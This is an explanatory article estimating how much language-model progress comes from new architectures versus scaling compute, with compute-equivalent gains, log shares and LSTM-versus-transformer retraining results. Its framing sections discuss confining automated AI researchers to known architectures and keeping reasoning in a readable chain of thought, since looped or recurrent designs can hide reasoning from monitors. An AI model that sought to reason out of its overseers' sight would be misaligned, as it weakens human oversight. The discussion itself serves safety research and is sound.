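# How much AI progress comes from new architectures, and how much from scaling established ones

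## What counts as architecture and how a share of progress is calculated

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. These models have improved very quickly since 2012. Over that time, developers used far more computing power for training, gathered more text and filtered it better, and found training methods that get more out of each calculation. Occasionally, they also changed the architecture. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how those operations connect. It doesn't include the network's size, data or training procedure. How much of the improvement came from changes in architecture?

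The answer matters for how to automate AI research safely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a research programme in which copies of one generation of AI work with human researchers to gather evidence that the next generation is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. One possible safeguard is confinement to known designs, a rule that automated researchers may improve models only within a list of established architectures. This rule would greatly slow progress if new architectures supply most of it, but may slow it only slightly if they supply little.

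The main reason for such a rule is that some designs are easier to oversee than others. Current models work through hard problems in a chain of thought, a written series of steps that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that this is partly a consequence of the architecture. They argue that other architectures would allow long reasoning with nothing written down, and that developers may therefore want to avoid them. A public dispute about this broke out in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design that runs some layers of the network repeatedly and so leaves part of the reasoning out of the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited how far it uses the design.

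### Training, LSTMs and transformers

Training starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions produce a higher loss. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2.9 to about 5.5%. An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the network, adjusts the parameters (the network's internal numbers) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. UT Austin's *How models are made* calls this stage pretraining and separates it from post-training, which then shapes the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens outputs that earn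 a reward.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, was the leading architecture for language modelling before 2017. It processes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state, using learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add. Anything the network retains from the first page of a document has to fit into that state. Training is also hard to speed up on modern chips, because the calculation for the thousandth token can't start until the 999 before it are finished.

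Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It uses an operation called attention instead of a running state. For each position, attention computes a weight for every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the model stacks many such layers. Since the whole text is available during training, the hardware can work on all positions at once.

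Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the contrast by bounding how long a chain of operations each design can run before it writes anything. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and internal vectors of D numbers, the bound grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), because attention has to add up T numbers, which parallel hardware can do in pairs in about log₂ T rounds. With recurrent blocks in place of attention, the bound grows as (L + T) log D. Lengthening a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore adds about one round of addition per layer to the transformer's chain, and a thousand steps to the recurrent network's. The short chain makes the transformer quick to train on parallel chips. It also pushes any long reasoning into text, where a monitor can read it.

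Several factors outside the architecture also strongly affect performance. The training recipe covers the choice of optimizer, the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage), the starting values of the parameters, and the balance between model size and amount of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so training a network with one billion parameters on 17 billion tokens of text takes about 10^20 FLOP. Software progress means any reduction in the compute needed for a given performance that comes from architecture, recipe or data. Many papers call this algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, giving his own view in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, considers that name a bit of a misnomer because much of the progress may come from better data.

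### From loss to compute-equivalent gain

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe the pattern with a scaling law of a standard form:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, so it depends on the dataset, not the model. The remainder, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. For small modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9. At that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by only 19%, and cutting it in half takes about 1,700 times as much.

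Differences in loss are therefore hard to interpret on their own, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by converting every improvement into compute. Researchers train one model without the improvement and another with it, each using compute C. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second model. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the improvement helps as much as using five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Each model should make the best use of its compute, or the ratio will partly reflect a badly tuned baseline.

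An example with invented numbers shows how the formula and the definition work together. Suppose an old method's loss follows L = 2 + 100·C^(−0.1), so it reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP. A new method lowers only the coefficient, from 100 to 90, which cuts the reducible loss by a tenth and brings the total to 2.9 with the same compute. The old method would have needed 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to reach that loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2.9. This result is very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same cut in reducible loss would give a gain of about 8.

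Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain over some reference method or year. The new model in the example used 10^20 FLOP of training compute, and its effective compute relative to the old method is 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

In this example the gain is the same at every compute budget because the two methods share an exponent. If the exponents differ, the gain changes with the budget, so a figure for the gain means little unless the budget is also given. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method performs as well with compute C/f(C) as the old method does with C. Such scale-dependent gains matter for the move from LSTMs to transformers.

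Effective compute has other weaknesses as a measure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Ege Erdil and colleagues, uses the concept but acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic advances to a single dimension. In particular, it treats a technique that reduces the compute needed for an existing capability like one that makes a new capability possible. Ho gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model reaches its level of capability with a fraction of the usual compute, which counts as a large gain even though the developers already had a model at least that good.

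### Why the shares use logarithms

Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so ordinary percentages can mislead. Each improvement's share depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. If a new architecture and better data each make training ten times as efficient, together they make it a hundred times as efficient. Counting the architecture first credits it with an increase of 9 (from 1 to 10) and the data with an increase of 90 (from 10 to 100). Counting the data first reverses these figures.

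Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, so in this case each improvement gets half. The share is the same in any base, but base 2 is convenient because it counts doublings.

Over roughly the past decade, training compute for language models rose a million-fold, and software gave a 22,000-fold gain, including a 7.2-fold gain from a new architecture. Multiplying the compute and software gains gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. These are round figures, and the next section gives their source.

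| Factor | Gain | Doublings | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,000,000× | 19.9 | 58% |
| New architecture | 7.2× | 2.8 | 8% |
| All other software | about 3,060× | 11.6 | 34% |
| Total | 22 billion× | 34.4 | 100% |

Software contributed 14.4 doublings, and the new architecture supplied 2.8 of them. That is about 20% of software progress and about 8% of all 34.4 doublings. Both percentages describe the same 7.2-fold gain, which means that models without the new architecture would need 7.2 times the compute to reach the same loss. The percentages don't measure how much worse models would be without it.

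The calculation assumes that separate gains multiply and that the growth in compute did not depend on architecture. The first assumption is only roughly true. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one by one, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the gain from all of them together was only 7.9. The second assumption is doubtful too. Patel and Han (2026) suggest in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that better model designs may have been valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and within memory limits. A log share counts any such benefit as compute, so it probably understates architecture's contribution.

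### Where the boundary lies

What counts as a new architecture can change the share as much as these assumptions do. Mixture of experts splits part of each layer into many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each token. By the definition above, this is an architectural change because it alters which operations the network performs. So is a new variant of attention that stores less information about earlier tokens. A new optimizer is part of the training recipe, because the network has the same structure whichever optimizer trained it.

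Some published estimates use different categories. Patel and Han compare "model recipes" from different years, which bundle the architecture with the optimizer, the starting values and the learning-rate schedule. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also groups architectures with optimizers, but puts the attention variants that make long texts practical in a separate category. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for everything except compute.

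What counts as architecture noticeably changes its calculated share of progress. Gundlach and colleagues used earlier studies to estimate that mixture of experts gives at most a 2-fold gain, and they measured a 1.67-fold gain from replacing stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, now a standard optimizer. If only the 7.2-fold gain counts as architecture, its log share of the 22,000-fold software gain is 20%. Adding the full 2-fold gain from mixture of experts raises the share to 27%, and adding the optimizer raises it to 32%. These shares combine figures from different studies and assume that the gains multiply, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. Attention variants for long texts would raise the share further, but Byrnes could find no good way to quantify them.

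One could also define new architecture much more strictly. Ho compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from almost six years later, and finds that algorithmically they "don't look that different", even though DeepSeek-V3 has mixture of experts and a different form of attention. By that standard, there has been hardly any new architecture since the transformer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly described architectural improvements as tweaks to the basic transformer that all current models use, in a 2025 passage quoted by Byrnes.

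The looped transformer, the kind of design at issue in the Astra dispute, is harder to classify. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeats a block of layers as many times as the user wants before it produces each token, and calls it a novel architecture. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka sees less of a break from earlier designs. He points out that reused layers add hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

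The following sections distinguish two kinds of architectural change. A change of family replaces the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text, as in the move from the LSTM's running state to the transformer's attention. A change within a family keeps that mechanism and alters something else. Mixture of experts, cheaper forms of attention and looped layers are all changes within the transformer family. Optimizers count as part of the training recipe. The 7.2-fold figure in the worked example refers to a change of family.

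This boundary suits the measurement of progress, but it does not closely match the concern about oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models probably allow less hidden step-by-step computation than ordinary transformers, while a looped transformer allows more with every extra pass. Both designs are within the family, so a rule that permitted designs by family alone would allow a looped transformer however many times it repeated its layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose tracking the hidden depth directly, with a measure that developers can calculate before training from the architecture, training recipe and deployment plans. They quote Pachocki's assurance that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

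## What the record of past models says

The 22,000-fold software gain and the 7.2-fold gain from a new architecture both come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted one formula to published results rather than training their own models. Later estimates mostly use past models in a similar way, so the method's steps and weaknesses matter for them too.

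### From 231 models to a halving time

Ho and colleagues' data cover 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model, the data include the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and a score on a standard test text. Two of the three test texts come from Wikipedia, and the third is an older collection called Penn Treebank. Papers usually give the score as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20.

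The starting formula is a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted to transformers in 2022. It splits compute into the two things it pays for, a larger model and more text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error that comes from the limited text. There is no place here for better software. Two models with the same N and D should have the same loss, whichever year they come from. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

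N_eff = N·e^(a·t) and D_eff = D·e^(b·t)

Here, t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are growth rates. If b were 0.7, one training token would be about as useful after a year as two were at the reference date.

The team then looked for the values of A, B, α, β, a and b that best reproduce the recorded losses. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and ranked them by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the others and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's loss. Their preferred variant sets the floor E to zero, because the data gave little information about it, and uses the same exponents and growth rates for every model.

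In that variant, the growth rates are about 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 for data. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so they add up to 0.96 for effective compute. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, each year of software progress cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2.7.

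Extending this rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 magnifies the uncertainty. A halving time of 7.5 months gives the 22,000-fold gain, 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, and the two ends of the interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. With a million-fold growth in training compute, scaling's share of the combined gain, on a log scale, would be 73% at the slow end and 45% at the fast end. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

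### Dividing the credit for better predictions

Log shares divide up the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in perplexity between particular pairs of models, where each factor's share again depends on the order in which the factors are counted. They handled this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Each factor's share is the average of what it adds across all possible orders.

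As an invented example, suppose perplexity falls from 100 to 40. More compute alone would have brought it to 60, and better algorithms alone to 70. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 40 points and algorithms for the remaining 20. If algorithms are counted first, each accounts for 30. Averaging the two orders gives 35 points for compute and 25 for algorithms, or 58% and 42% of the improvement.

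For the real models, the team divided the credit among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. In the table, "scaling" is the sum of the first two and "algorithms" is the sum of the last two.

| Earlier model | Later model | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
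| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

Across all the pairs of models they compared, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for 19% of the improvement between the 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3.

The 21% in the middle row is the effect of two years of average software progress, because the formula behind the table uses dates but not architectures. It would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM with the same size and training data. Measuring the transformer's own contribution required a separate calculation.

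### How a 4.6% lower loss becomes a 7.2-fold gain

For that calculation, the team added a factor to the formula that multiplies the predicted loss of the 103 transformers in the data and leaves the 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, unchanged. The best value was about 0.954, so with the same size, training data and date, a transformer had a reducible loss about 4.6% lower than the older designs (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%).

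Achieving that small improvement by scaling takes much more compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If a developer divides compute C optimally between parameters and data, loss falls in proportion to C^(−k) under the formula, where k = αβ/(α + β). The main fit has α = 0.068 and β = 0.040, so k is about 0.025. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 1.7%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 5.6%. To lower it by 4.6%, compute has to grow by a factor of (1/0.954)^(1/0.025), which is about 6.5. Including the transformer term in the formula shifts the exponents slightly and raises this factor to about 9. The team's own numerical calculation gave 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

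The gain is large mainly because the fitted exponent is so small. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 and floor of 1.9, cutting a loss of 3.0 by 4.6% would be equivalent to using only about 4 times the compute. The comparison is rough because their floor is for a different text.

The 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of average software progress. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper, Ho and colleagues raised their estimates of the transformer's effect to a 5.4% cut in loss, a 9.6-fold gain (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) and 23% of software progress, up from 20%. They also lowered their estimate of the halving time in their preferred variant to 6.1 months. Across all their variants, the median was 7.5 months, but the 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 22.5 months, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula.

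Transformers probably make better use of long texts than recurrent networks do, but the study did not control for the length of text that each model could draw on. Tests with more than about 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger advantage for transformers.

Translation offers a more direct comparison. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the 2017 transformer matched a translation model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and one from a year earlier with 9 times less. Both earlier models were recurrent networks. These gains include other improvements made in the meantime, so the 9-fold figure, which covers only one year, is probably the better guide to the architecture's contribution. It is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

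### The same question in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown mainly studied image recognition. They took AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and measured how much compute later networks needed to match its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best one, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less, which works out to a halving every 16 months.

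Much of this gain looks architectural. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer), batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), automated design search, and better choices of network size. GoogLeNet, an early design with sparser connections, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. But Hernandez and Brown relied partly on the designers' own explanations and did not run all the ablations needed to measure each change's share. The training recipe also mattered, since a smoother learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

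When progress is measured against a fixed target, such as AlexNet's accuracy, the result also depends on how hard the target is. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with a little more compute, and very important if it is hard, because an old network might need an almost unlimited amount. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to 0.7 months for a target of 88%. Hernandez and Brown were aware of the problem and thought 44-fold might be a serious underestimate, since it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible.

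Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to results from many networks instead of using a fixed target, and Ho and colleagues later applied the same approach to language models. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that compute requirements halve every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI, the research group behind both studies, summarizes the Shapley shares as roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. The share for algorithms was 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, an improved network from a few years later, but only 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the much larger BiT-L. The share for algorithms also fell in language models. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because spending on compute accelerated, since they find no sign that software progress slowed after the transformer.

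### Why the estimates could be badly wrong

All these fits measure software progress as the improvement that growth in compute and data doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of scaling therefore causes an error in the estimate of software progress.

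Differences in skill between developers are a likely source of error, because the formula assigns the same software quality to every model from the same year, whether it comes from a leading company or a university. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this distorts the result if developers choose their amount of compute or data partly according to how good their algorithms are. If the best developers also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to the data and understates software progress. If developers with good algorithms use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overstates it. In Whitfill's simulation, where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and skill lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

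Developers seem to differ widely in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that this amount varies by up to 61-fold between them, while improvements that all developers share gave only a 7.5-fold gain. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a log scale, the shared improvements make up about 19% of the combined gain from shared improvements and compute growth.

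The direction of the bias is harder to settle. Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so the rate could be about nine times too high. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and nine years of software progress would reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of three.

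Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One reason, according to Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where a steep curve and a shallow one are hard to tell apart. Still, Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

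This error would affect the transformer's share of software progress less than it would affect the total. If both exponents are too low by a similar factor, correcting them shrinks the value of the transformer and of all other software by about the same proportion on a log scale, so the transformer's share of software progress would stay close to 20%. Its share of all progress, including compute, would fall from about 8% to under 2%.

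Another difficulty is that newer models usually also use more compute, so a fit can't easily separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues left out the transformers to see how fast the older designs had improved. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that the software might have got worse.

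The "algorithmic progress" measured in these studies also includes improvements in data quality. In the preferred fit, nearly all the progress comes from better use of data. Algorithms may have learned more from each token, or developers may have found better tokens, and the formula can't distinguish the two. The finding that data mattered most is also fragile. Epoch AI's Ho says that in a similar later analysis, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. Byrnes, in the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that better training data explains much of the original estimate, because it does little for perplexity on a fixed text. Separating data from algorithms takes controlled experiments, which a later section covers.

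The most important assumption for architecture is that every design has the same exponents, which leaves almost no room for scale-dependent gains. Byrnes imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that period, the method could give an estimate of a tenfold software gain even though no software had improved. One reader replied that the data include many models of different sizes and dates after 2018, which should in principle let the fit separate the two effects.

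Ho and colleagues tested variants in which the exponents could change, and these predicted the missing losses about as well as their preferred one. The historical record therefore doesn't show which description is right. The next section covers Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, which address this question directly.

### Estimates since 2024

Newer estimates are mostly higher but no more precise. Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI collects three from 2025: one by Aaron Scher, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Ho with a new group of colleagues. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year.

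| Estimate | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, recalculated on updated data | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and new colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2–50 (95%) |
| Same study, simpler regression | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The 2025 estimates all include some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Ho's best guess of about tenfold a year is meant to cover post-training in full, but there is little public data on how much compute developers spend on it. Ho also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

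Some of the higher figures come from picking a level of capability and tracking the least training compute needed to reach it. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement. A steadier comparison uses GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

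Later publications in 2026 have not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a 2025 estimate of about 6. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) cited published estimates from 3 to 60.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) reports more agreement between estimates. It compares Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate with a figure of 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), derived from the falling price of running models that score equally well on a test of graduate-level science and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The two rates are close, but they may have different causes. Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation from ever better large models, which would make running a model cheaper without making the best models cheaper to train.

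Whether software or compute contributed more depends on which estimate of software progress is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year. If software improves 3 times a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, it accounts for 59%, and the low and high ends of Ho's interval give 30% and 71%. None of these software estimates separates architecture from other software improvements.

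### Amodei's fourfold estimate and the double-counting objection

Developers can see improvements that they never publish, so an estimate from inside a company could help. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) describes software improvements as "compute multipliers". It says leading companies regularly find small ones worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes find medium ones worth about 2 times, and very occasionally find one worth about 10 times. Amodei guesses that together they are now worth about 4 times the compute each year, up from the 1.68 times a year that his team at OpenAI published in 2020. The 1.68 figure matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which is for image recognition, not language.

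Byrnes finds the fourfold figure hard to believe. Compounded annually over seven years, it would come to about 16,000-fold, and even a generous reading of Amodei, according to Byrnes, implies at least 3,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all the improvements since 2018 in architecture, optimizers and similar techniques at less than tenfold, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data.

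Byrnes suspects that much of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed during training. The company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software to bring it back to 60%. The company might record the repair as a 1.5-fold software gain. An outsider who compares the two training runs sees more chips running at the same 60%, and counts the whole increase as compute. Multiplying the two figures counts the repair twice. The same can happen when engineers adapt training to the lower-precision arithmetic of a new chip.

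Byrnes is right that such repairs belong under compute if training compute means the number of operations performed. Amodei's multipliers, however, measure savings in money, and they explicitly include ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei gives no breakdown, so it is unknown how much of the fourfold figure comes from that efficiency. Large published training runs used about 30% of their chips' top speed in 2019 and 38% to 55% in later years, according to figures one reader posted under Byrnes's article, which suggests there was limited room for lasting gains of this kind.

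Other readers defended Amodei. Some thought the multipliers obviously include better data, although the essay doesn't list data among its examples. Others noted that Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and said progress had probably sped up since 2020, so compounding the fourfold rate over seven years exaggerates the total. Byrnes accepts this only to a small extent, and expects that easy improvements were more plentiful in 2020 than now.

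## The move from LSTMs to transformers, tested by retraining

The historical estimates assume that every architecture has the same scaling exponent, so they can't show whether the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining both designs under the same conditions, in a paper published in November 2025, presented at ICML in 2026 and revised that November. They found that the lead grows with compute. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, it accounts for most of the software progress they could identify.

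### Training small networks of each kind

The team trained three families of networks, which were standard LSTMs, modern transformers and 2017-style transformers. The LSTM settings were based on a careful 2017 tuning study, and the 2017-style transformers were the modern ones with four components switched back to their older versions. The networks had between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with billions in current models. They all learned from C4, a public collection of web text, in pieces of 128 tokens.

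A poorly chosen learning rate can ruin such a comparison, so the team tried a range of rates at four or more sizes in each family, fitted a trend between a network's width and its best rate, and used it to set the rate at every size. They put the same effort into tuning each family. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. LSTM developers had usually needed dropout, but it hurt performance when web text was plentiful. Turning it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

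For each family, the team took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer exponents are close, so the later changes to components barely affected how fast loss falls with compute. Ten times as much compute cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by 14%, compared with 19% for the modern transformer.

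### How the gain grows with compute

The fitted curves for the modern transformer and the LSTM are:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The transformer has the larger coefficient, so it would perform worse than the LSTM at very small compute budgets. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, and above that the transformer's advantage grows.

The compute-equivalent gain at a given loss is the compute the LSTM needs to reach that loss divided by the compute the transformer needs. Solving each equation for C gives (39.7/R)^(1/0.067) FLOP for the LSTM and (86.2/R)^(1/0.093) FLOP for the transformer, where R is the reducible loss.

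| Reducible loss | Total loss | Transformer compute | LSTM compute | Gain from rounded exponents | Gain in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 | 29 |

The paper's figures are slightly higher because they come from unrounded exponents. Solving for compute means raising a number to the power of about 11 or 15, which magnifies small rounding errors. The measurements are also noisy. At a loss of 5.3, individual training curves give a gain of 5.9, while the fitted curves give 7.9.

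The gain also depends on whose compute budget is held fixed. Suppose an LSTM has budget C, and the question is how much less a transformer would need to match it. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives:

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024·C^0.28

Now suppose the transformer has budget C, and the question is how much more an LSTM would need to catch up. The same two curves give:

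g(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.0000094·C^0.39

The functions f and g differ because a transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM with the same budget C, and the gain is larger at lower losses. If the curves were parallel, f and g would be the same constant.

| Budget held fixed | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 14 | 37 |
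| 10^20 FLOP | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340 | 3,200 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the choice changes the answer almost tenfold, although the predicted losses are the same either way. The LSTM would reach a loss of about 3.2 and the transformer about 2.7, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 4% and 7% for the right token. The multiplier is so large because the LSTM's curve is very flat by then, so even a modest improvement takes an enormous amount of compute.

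### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, which used far more compute than these experiments. Combining the results with estimates for other improvements, they found a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a log scale. The remaining factor of 9.5 comes mainly from a 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, and from smaller changes that help about equally at every scale.

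These figures are from the current version. The first version gave a total of 6,930-fold, including 725-fold for the move to an early transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website still gives that total, and several commentaries rely on it. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the transformer's share, which works out to about 74% in the first version.

The revised total of 3,360-fold is smaller than the historical estimate of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, but on a log scale it accounts for 81% of that estimate. This agreement only weakly supports the extrapolation because the historical estimate is so uncertain. In the first version of the paper, the team suggested that better data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) or many small uncounted changes could explain the gap that remained at the time.

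### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

If an efficiency gain grows with compute, software can appear to improve every year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which rises each year at the pace of the largest real models. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, while its advantage over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of two.

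The team assumes that frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year. By the formulas above, the gain then grows by a factor of 4.2^0.28 (49%) a year if the LSTM's budget follows that trend, and by a factor of 4.2^0.39 (75%) if the transformer's does. The paper's 63% falls between the two.

The zero is less certain than the example suggests, because the example assumes that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain also grows with compute. If those studies are right, efficiency would rise against both baselines, but at different rates.

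The 63% describes how quickly LSTMs, now an obsolete design, would have fallen behind, so a forecast can't simply carry that rate forward. For a developer who already uses transformers, that growth brings no improvement over current models, and the measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

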